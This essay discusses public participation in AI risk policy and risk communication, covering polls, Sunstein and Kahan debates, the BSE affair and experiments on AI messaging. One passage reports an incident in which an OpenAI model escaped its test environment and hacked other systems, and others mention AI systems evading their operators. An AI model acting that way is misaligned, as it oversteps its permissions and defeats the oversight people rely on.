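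Suppose two ministers have to decide whether a company may release an AI system for biological research. Both accept a forecast that the system will lead to medicines that save 2,000 lives, but that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance someone will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. On average, that is 1,000 deaths against 2,000 lives saved, so the first minister votes to allow the release. The second votes against it. She thinks a million deaths at once are much worse than a million separate deaths, because whole communities would collapse. She also objects that the company's customers would get most of the medicines, while the epidemic would kill people who had never heard of the system.

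Shrader-Frechette mentions a proposal to count *n* simultaneous deaths as *n*² deaths. If the second minister follows it, the epidemic counts as a trillion deaths, and she will approve the system only if the chance of an epidemic is below 1 in 500 million. The first minister will approve it if the chance is below 1 in 500. New evidence could change either vote, but they will still disagree if the probability is between those two limits. The squaring rule seems too strong, since it treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to a million separate deaths. But no scientist can say how much extra weight a mass disaster deserves, and it is reasonable to ask the people who would be in it.

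Values also affect the estimate itself. In the 1980s, scientists disagreed about dichloromethane, a solvent in paint strippers that caused cancer in mice. For people with lifetime exposure, industry's model estimated a yearly chance of death of about 4 in 100 million, which regulators would normally ignore. Other scientists used a more conventional model and estimated about 4 in a million, which regulators would normally act on. Nobody knew how the solvent caused cancer, so nobody could show which model was right. Officials had to choose between the risk of restricting a safe chemical and the risk of permitting a dangerous one. Shrader-Frechette argues that in such cases they should protect the public before the producer.

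Experts on AI disagree by a similar factor about the probability of existential catastrophe. Members of the public can't say which group is right, but they are as entitled as any expert to say which mistake they would rather the government made.

### The case for shielding policy from panics

Stephen Breyer argued in 1993, a year before he joined the US Supreme Court, that public fear made American regulation wasteful. *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (Zubler, 1994), a review of Breyer's book of the same name, repeats some of his examples. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million raised the number of days a year a child could safely eat the dirt from 70 to 245, although the site was a swamp where no child was likely to eat any. A sewage rule meant to save one life every five years would have caused about ten cancer deaths in the same period, because it encouraged incineration.

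In Breyer's "vicious circle", people overestimate a risk, Congress responds with strict but inconsistent rules, scientists are too uncertain to defend those rules convincingly, and the public becomes more suspicious and demands more. Breyer wanted a small group of civil servants, experienced in several agencies and protected from political pressure, to set priorities across the government. Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer answered that voters already delegate most decisions, and that Congress can supervise a few clear policy choices more easily than hundreds of scattered ones. Zubler accepts Breyer's economics but worries that such a group wouldn't know where its authority should end.

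Cass Sunstein, the critic of group deliberation, makes a similar case in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). A hostile 2005 review of *Laws of Fear* in the magazine *America* lists his three remedies. Regulators should reserve special precaution for potentially catastrophic hazards, use cost-benefit analysis to correct exaggerated fears, and set sensible defaults from which people can depart, sometimes at a price.

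Governments that followed Sunstein or Breyer could still restrict AI companies. Human extinction is a potential catastrophe, so Sunstein's first remedy could justify strong precautions against loss of control, and they would be just as justified if only 20 percent of Americans were concerned. Breyer's civil servants might also be stricter than the voters, since experts on the LEAP panel thought a major AI disaster by 2050 much more likely than the public did.

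Suitable experts are hard to find. A group that ranks chemicals by how many people they kill needs at least rough agreement about the numbers, and AI specialists have no such agreement about AI. Many also work for the companies they would regulate. Bringing in more experts may not help. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* describes Nelkin's research on disputes over a nuclear power plant in New York State and a runway at Boston's airport. Expert advice clarified the choices but also increased the conflict, and people trusted the experts who supported their side.

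### Consent and compensation

Slovic's defence of lay judgement, that people care about more than a death toll, is also a reply to Breyer and Sunstein. Shrader-Frechette (2003) develops it in *Risk and Reason*, a review of Sunstein's book. She considers cost-benefit analysis necessary but not sufficient. By her account, Sunstein said industrial toxins killed 60,000 Americans a year, and he called it irrational to demand spending on them without also demanding programmes to improve diet and exercise. She replies that people have a right to decide how much they exercise, but a factory has no right to put its waste in their bodies. The risk from AI is more like factory waste, because someone who refuses to use a chatbot would still suffer if people lost control of a powerful system.

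In her earlier book, Shrader-Frechette compares public hazards to medical experiments. A doctor who is sure that a treatment is safe still needs the patient's consent, and people who accept a higher risk for others' benefit deserve compensation. She wants companies and residents to negotiate both consent and compensation.

This is hard to apply to AI, because a catastrophe could affect everyone. If a company needed every person's consent, anyone could veto any system. In practice governments have to consent for their citizens, but most of the world's population has no vote in the countries where the leading companies operate. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction either. For risks that money can't compensate for, Shrader-Frechette says society must first ask whether it can avoid them by giving up the benefits. A survey or a vote can help answer that question, because it is about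 what people value.

Her argument about liability is easier to use. American law capped nuclear plant owners' liability for an accident at $7.2 billion, while a Soviet economist put the cost of Chernobyl at $283 billion or more. She argues that if a catastrophe is as unlikely as the industry claims, a promise to pay in full should cost very little. A company might still want a cap because even one very unlikely accident would bankrupt it, so wanting a cap doesn't prove that accidents are likely. But a government could reasonably ask AI companies that call disasters improbable to accept full liability for them, at least for disasters after which lawsuits would still be possible.

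### Fears that express a way of life

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic, Braman and Gastil, 2006) argues that Sunstein treats people as bad at calculating risk when they are really judging what kind of society they want. It calls this *cultural cognition*, the tendency to see risks in ways that fit and reinforce one's cultural outlook. Someone who admires self-reliance, for example, may find guns less dangerous than someone who values collective protection does. This would explain why many disputes about risk divide the public rather than set it against the experts. It would also mean that officials who overrule a fear are rejecting a view about how people should live. The paper concedes that the best argument for Sunstein's programme may be that it could keep the law out of a bitter contest over whose values the law endorses.

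In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition results from people's limited ability to process information, partly because they pick up beliefs from those around them. He argued that officials in a democracy must respect citizens' values but needn't act on their factual mistakes. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that nobody committed to democracy can dismiss popular views of risk as mere products of limited reasoning.

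Kahan returned to the argument ten years later in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*. If cultural cognition were a mental shortcut, people who reason carefully should be less divided. In several studies they were the most divided, on subjects including climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. In experiments they used their skill to find evidence for their own side and explain away the rest. Kahan considers this rational for an individual, because her opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends over it.

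These results count against Sunstein's diagnosis, but they strengthen his point about facts. A factual belief that people hold out of loyalty to their group is poor evidence, however cleverly they defend it, and a legislator can respect the loyalty without adopting the belief. Kahan himself fears that a society in which everyone reasons out of group loyalty will be slow to recognise real dangers.

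AI may still be at an early stage of this process. Fortune reports that in the October AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But most people in both parties agreed that the government should keep it under human control. A rule may therefore last longer if lawmakers present it as a way to keep people in charge rather than as a victory over technology companies.

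### Three reasons to let the public take part

Daniel Fiorino, who advised the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three arguments for public participation in decisions about risk. The National Academies' 1996 volume *Understanding Risk* also uses them.

- The *substantive* argument is that participation improves decisions, because lay judgements can be as sound as experts' or sounder.
- The *instrumental* argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate, so they work better in practice.
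- The *normative* argument is that people in a democracy have a right to a say in what affects them.

Only the substantive argument depends on public intuitions being accurate, and they need to be accurate only about the matter people are helping to decide. A driver who knows that managers never check dismissals can improve a rule about human oversight even if her estimate of extinction risk is useless. The instrumental argument depends on people accepting the decision, which they might do even when it is a mistake. That makes it the easiest of the three arguments to abuse, since an agency could hold hearings just to make its decision popular. The normative argument would hold even if every lay belief about AI were false.

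Fiorino (1989) thinks people have sensible reasons for worrying more about a waste facility in their neighbourhood than about radon in their homes. Radon is the greater danger to health, but people also consider what the facility would do to their community. But some of them may not know about radon, and an official should find out whether that explains their views before deferring to them.

### Whether more people make better decisions

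In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends a stronger version of the substantive argument, drawing on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page on group problem solving. The best problem solvers often think alike, so they get stuck at the same point. A more varied group can do better, even if its members are less able, because one person may see the next step where another is stuck. Landemore argues that including more people usually brings in more ways of thinking, so the many can be smarter than the few.

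The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Kling quotes, replies that citizens who share the same wrong picture of the world lack the variety that Hong and Page's result requires, and that their errors won't cancel out. Somin (2016), in *Why Political Ignorance Undermines the Wisdom of the Many*, accepts that variety could help but doubts that any real democracy will meet Landemore's conditions, because voters know too little and modern government is too large and complicated.

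Brennan's alternative is *epistocracy*, in which people who know more have more political power. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023) discusses his proposals, which include exams for voters and extra votes for the knowledgeable. But Kahan's research suggests that an exam favouring careful reasoners could fill the electorate with the people who are best at defending what their own side already believes.

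Hong and Page's result assumes that a group can recognise a good answer when someone offers it, which is true for some questions about AI but not others. If a nurse proposes a way to run a hospital without its scheduling system, the staff can try it for a day, but if she estimates a 3 percent chance of extinction, nobody can check whether that is closer to the truth than 0.1 percent. Landemore's argument therefore gives governments a much stronger reason to involve ordinary people in designing safeguards than to ask them how likely the disaster is.

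A government could get much of that variety of thinking without consulting everyone. Landemore's critics at Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) accept that democracy beats oligarchy but question whether rule by all beats rule by nearly all. A few hundred people chosen by lot would think in many different ways, and they would have time to learn about the issue, which most voters don't have.

### What Americans ask for

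Americans differ about how dangerous AI is, but large majorities want the government to restrain it. In one of the autumn polls, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about *superintelligence*, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reports the results in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
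|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, September | How important is it that the United States establish guardrails for AI? | 74% very, 17% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, September | What should American AI companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
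| AP-NORC, October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | How much control would humans keep over it? | 61% little or none |

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 77 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, but most of them chose slowing down. CBS News also found a preference for slowing over stopping. Politico's 48 percent for a pause is higher than Quinnipiac's 30 percent for a stop, probably because Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option. A politician could fairly say that Americans want slower development, but not that most want it to stop.

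Some of these preferences depend on beliefs about facts. The share of voters who oppose superintelligence is close to the share who expect people to keep little or no control over it. If most opponents object for that reason, their opposition is only as sound as their forecast, and good evidence that people could stay in control should change their minds. Treating the opposition of the 58 percent as a value that policy must respect would then let a weak forecast influence policy.

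Support for independent standards is less affected by this problem. A person can want an outside inspector to test a system without believing that it is dangerous, just as people want inspectors to check lifts they expect to be safe. But the only drawback included in the question was slower development, and support might have been lower if the question had also included higher prices or a Chinese lead. AP-NORC's results are somewhat reassuring about China, because slightly less than half of Americans rated competition with it as highly important, far fewer than said so about human control. Pollsters could separate values from forecasts better by fixing the probability in the question. They might ask whether people would accept a powerful new system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of it, and then change the number.

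Only 6 percent of voters put AI in their top two issues early this summer, though. People can want something without considering it urgent, and hardly anyone would list food inspection as a top issue in a country where the food is safe. But a legislator can ignore 86 percent of the public if those people won't vote on the subject, especially when a company that opposes the rule cares about little else. Voters who do care also have no obvious choice, since few Americans think either party handles AI better.

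### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have gathered public views themselves. In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. Its sample questions included when a chatbot should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. The teams built prototypes, and OpenAI set up a group to continue the work. In 2025, OpenAI compared the opinions of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised some passages where the two differed.

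Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project went further towards changing a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", the kind of list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. About half of it overlapped with the company's own version, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic used that model only for research, but in 2024 it added one of the project's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

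Both companies, like Meta in its forums, asked the public how an AI system should treat its users. Those questions suit public consultation because they are mostly about values and anyone who has used a chatbot can answer them. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. Neither asked whether it should build more powerful systems, or how quickly.

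## Communicate with the public about AI risk

People who think the 73 percent are mistaken usually want to calm them, while those who agree with them usually want to alarm everyone else. Both groups tend to assume that people hold the wrong view because nobody has given them the facts.

### Why more facts often fail

Brian Wynne and other sociologists called this assumption the *deficit model*, because it explains public attitudes by a lack of knowledge. It was common among British scientists in the 1980s, when many hoped that people who understood science better would support it more. Nick Allum and his colleagues tested this in 2008 by combining 193 surveys from 40 countries, and found that people who knew more science viewed it more favourably, but only slightly.

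*80 questions for UK biological security* notes that simply telling people something is risky does little to change their behaviour. This may partly explain why so few householders test for radon.

Dismissing people's concerns for lack of statistical evidence seems to produce distrust, according to *Real or Illusory?*, a set of case studies of environmental health scares in north-west England. When officials involved residents from the start, residents accepted the result of an investigation even if it wasn't what they had hoped for. A few case studies can't show how often this happens. People also still need facts. Parents worried about the MMR vaccine needed to know that researchers had compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children, because that answered their question.

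### British beef and the fear of alarm

In 1986, British vets identified a fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Officials thought it would probably behave like scrapie, a similar sheep disease that doesn't infect people. According to a parliamentary debate in Hansard (2001), ministers knew by February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health, but the public did not know this. In 1989 the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The next year the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996, ministers announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

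A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, it found that the government had not deliberately lied, but had mistakenly run a campaign of reassurance to prevent panic and protect beef exports. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) explains how true statements misled people. Officials believed beef was safe as long as the food industry followed the precautions, but some of their statements left out that condition, so people concluded that BSE couldn't infect them. The government did not hide new findings about BSE, but it never told the public that infection now looked more likely, which is partly why people felt betrayed in 1996.

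Leaving out the condition may also have made it harder to meet. The inquiry found serious failures to enforce the safety rules, and a slaughterhouse worker who has heard that BSE can't harm people has little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord.

*BSE in the UK* describes official communication that did not mention uncertainty, apparently because officials feared the public would overreact. They were right that most people who ate beef would come to no harm, since 178 people died in a country of nearly 60 million. But they could not have known how many would die, because the disease takes years to appear.

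The inquiry concluded that advisers should not water down their assessment of a risk to avoid alarming people, The Independent reported. It also wanted the government's chief scientists to be free to give their advice in public, so that people could check what ministers told them, according to *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society*. The new Food Standards Agency promised to say when there was uncertainty or risk, Just Food reported. *BSE in the UK* found that the agency did not fully keep this promise when discussing possible BSE in sheep.

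*A model framework to communicate the risks associated with aflatoxins* describes how Ireland's food safety authority handled a scare about contaminated pork. The authority publicised the problem widely and recalled all the affected products, and safe pork was back in the shops within six days. Laboratories can test pork for contamination, which makes it easier to say when the danger is over, but nobody has a comparable test for loss of control of AI.

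An AI company that calls its new model safe may mean it is safe if the monitoring works and nobody steals the model. If the company leaves those conditions out, it makes the same mistake as the British government.

### Why trust is hard to win back

Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that organisations lose trust more easily than they gain it. He and his colleagues had asked 103 students how much each of 45 hypothetical news stories about a nuclear power plant near their homes would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news generally lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

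Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Newspapers can report a cover-up, but a year without one gives them no definite event to report. People also tend to find bad news more credible, and those who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds. Later researchers found that people who already trust an organisation often discount bad news about it, so the asymmetry isn't universal. But few Americans trust AI company leaders, so another reassuring statement from one of them will probably achieve little. Judging by the students Slovic surveyed, a company would gain more trust by giving outside inspectors the power to stop a release.

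### Find out what people already believe

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the *mental-models method* as an alternative to the deficit model and set it out in *Risk Communication* (2002). The method starts from what people already believe about how a hazard works. When the four studied radon, they found that some people thought it would contaminate a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste would. A leaflet about lung cancer would have frightened these people and left them unaware that a builder can fix the problem.

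The method has five steps.

1. Draw a diagram of what specialists know, with arrows from each cause to its effects, and mark the points where somebody could reduce the risk.
2. Interview people, starting with an open question such as "Tell me about radon". The interviewer follows up whatever they mention and avoids supplying new ideas. After 20 or 30 interviews, few new beliefs come up.
3. Give a larger sample a questionnaire to find out how common each belief is.
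4. Write a message about the gaps and mistakes that affect people's decisions, and leave the others alone.
5. Test the message on new readers, revise it and test it again.

For loss of control, the diagram would include how capable a system is, whether it tends to evade its operators, what the operators let it access and whether they could manage without it. The diagram has to include people as well as machines. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that people debating AI risk can mistake the human autonomy that drives the harm for autonomy in the machine.

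The interviewer should not assume that everyone understands "loss of control" the same way. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a volunteer's account of campaigning in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate with an AI safety agenda. One reader commented that ordinary people use the phrase to mean that companies, governments and employers control AI and ordinary people don't. Another said that people often ask him whether AI will take over the world.

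The beliefs in this table are guesses about what interviews might find.

| Possible belief | What the message could add | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control means that companies use AI on me without asking | It can also mean that the companies themselves can't stop a system | Whether to regulate how companies test AI, as well as how they use it |
| Someone can always switch it off | A hospital may depend on it, or copies may be running elsewhere | Whether to require shutdown drills |
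| An AI would have to hate us, as in *Terminator* | It could do harm while pursuing a goal its makers never intended | Whether a friendly chatbot still needs testing |
| Nothing can be done | Companies can limit what a system has access to | Whether to take part at all |

The method works best when specialists agree, as they largely do about radon. They disagree about loss of control, so the diagram has to show where. Specialists can lack relevant knowledge too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety ideas worried least. They may worry less because they haven't seen the arguments, or they may not have read the arguments because they already considered the danger far-fetched.

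### What experiments on AI messages have found

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines affect people's views of AI risk in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. The headlines about a threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

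Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. The result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing dozens of hypotheses. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants also considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

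The experiments used only five headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that extinction warnings could still divert research money or regulators' attention, even if ordinary people can worry about both. The experiments did not test whether this happens.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups.

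This ranking shows which messages people preferred, but not how many people each one persuaded, if any. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme.

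In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August script, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

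Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so we can't be sure the incident made the difference. The July groups had also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A script that promised miraculous gains in health, food and the economy did badly, so exaggerating AI's benefits may not reassure people.

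In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", made little difference. They also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing, but the result for loss of control was inconclusive. So a text about catastrophe may lower people's opinion of AI in general without clearly changing their view of the danger it describes. The readers answered different questions about safety testing before and after, and the researchers did not compare them with a control group, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the questions.

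### Speaking plainly or starting with familiar harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk openly about extinction. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that they should. He says that people notice when speakers hide their real concern, and that many are ready to hear it. He adds that the remedies for fake videos or lost jobs would not stop anyone from building a superhuman AI, and that there may not be time to introduce the subject gradually.

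Soares's evidence is mostly about influential people. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where guests worried about AI cautiously mentioned Iranian nuclear material, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity. Soares also sent his book to about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But he acknowledges that most of the elected officials and AI workers he approached declined to comment. People can also praise a book without supporting the policies in it.

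Soares and a friend who helped draft a California AI safety bill drew opposite lessons from its veto. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill made the danger sound unreal because it mainly required annual safety reports. He concedes that the veto didn't favour either view, since both could explain it.

The New York volunteer spoke to voters who had already stopped to read a campaign flyer, and he found that about 90 percent of them stayed for a full conversation in which he said that people could lose control of AI. He avoided asking whether they feared extinction more than unemployment, so his approach was less blunt than the one Soares recommends.

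Trippenbach and colleagues would start by talking to the public about jobs and children. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, though they admit they have not tested these explanations on AI. They hope public anger about present harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They accept that it might lead only to measures like age limits on chatbots.

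Each side's evidence is about a different audience. An official at a private dinner may welcome a frank talk about extinction, but the same talk might not get a warehouse worker to sign a petition. Jain's poll supports Trippenbach and colleagues on this point, because most voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction did not rank it among their top issues. The right approach also depends on the policy a campaigner wants. Worry about children could lead to a law on safety testing but is unlikely to lead to a ban on superintelligence.

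A speaker can honestly start with job losses if he cares about them and says what else worries him. The August dial-test script did this by moving from present harms to a real incident and then to catastrophe. If the speaker cares only about extinction and never mentions it, his listeners can't judge his real reasons.

### When a campaign changes the polls

Suppose a safety group advertises in one state, and concern about human survival there rises from 60 to 73 percent while staying at 60 in similar states. The extra 13 points measure how well the advertising worked. They would have appeared whether or not AI was dangerous, so citing them as independent support for the group's warning would be another form of double counting.

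In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recounts that two months later, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement in a poll for the AI Policy Institute. Nobody knows how many would have agreed without the publicity. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred regulatory guardrails. That may be a sound measure of what voters want, but an organisation that favours regulation chose the question and the headline.

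Conversely, industry campaigns can lower public concern without making AI safer. Trippenbach and colleagues mention several new Super PACs that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. These American political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections. If their advertisements reduced concern from 73 to 60 percent, a company that had paid for them couldn't cite the drop as evidence that AI was safer.

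A campaign's success would be evidence that AI is dangerous only if the same campaign would have done worse had AI been safe. There is a hint of this in the dial tests, where the conservatives found a real incident more persuasive than company leaders' warnings. But for anyone who already knows about the incident, the focus groups' reaction to it adds no further evidence of danger.

A campaigner can still fairly say that most people now support his policy. To find out how much of that support he created, he could advertise in randomly chosen towns, poll both those towns and the others, and publish both results.

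### Practices for an honest communicator

- Attach the conditions to any reassurance. "This model is safe if the monitoring works" is longer than "this model is safe", but people won't feel deceived if the monitoring fails.
- Say which outcome you mean, how likely you think it is and by when, and mention that specialists disagree.
- If your estimate changes, announce it, even if no single new finding seems important enough.
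- Say what worries you most, even if you begin with something else.
- When you describe an incident, include what the system's instructions were, what harm it did and what stopped it.
- Test whether people understand your message as well as whether it persuades them, and include people who disagree with you.
- Before citing a poll as evidence about the danger, say whether you paid for it or campaigned to change the result.
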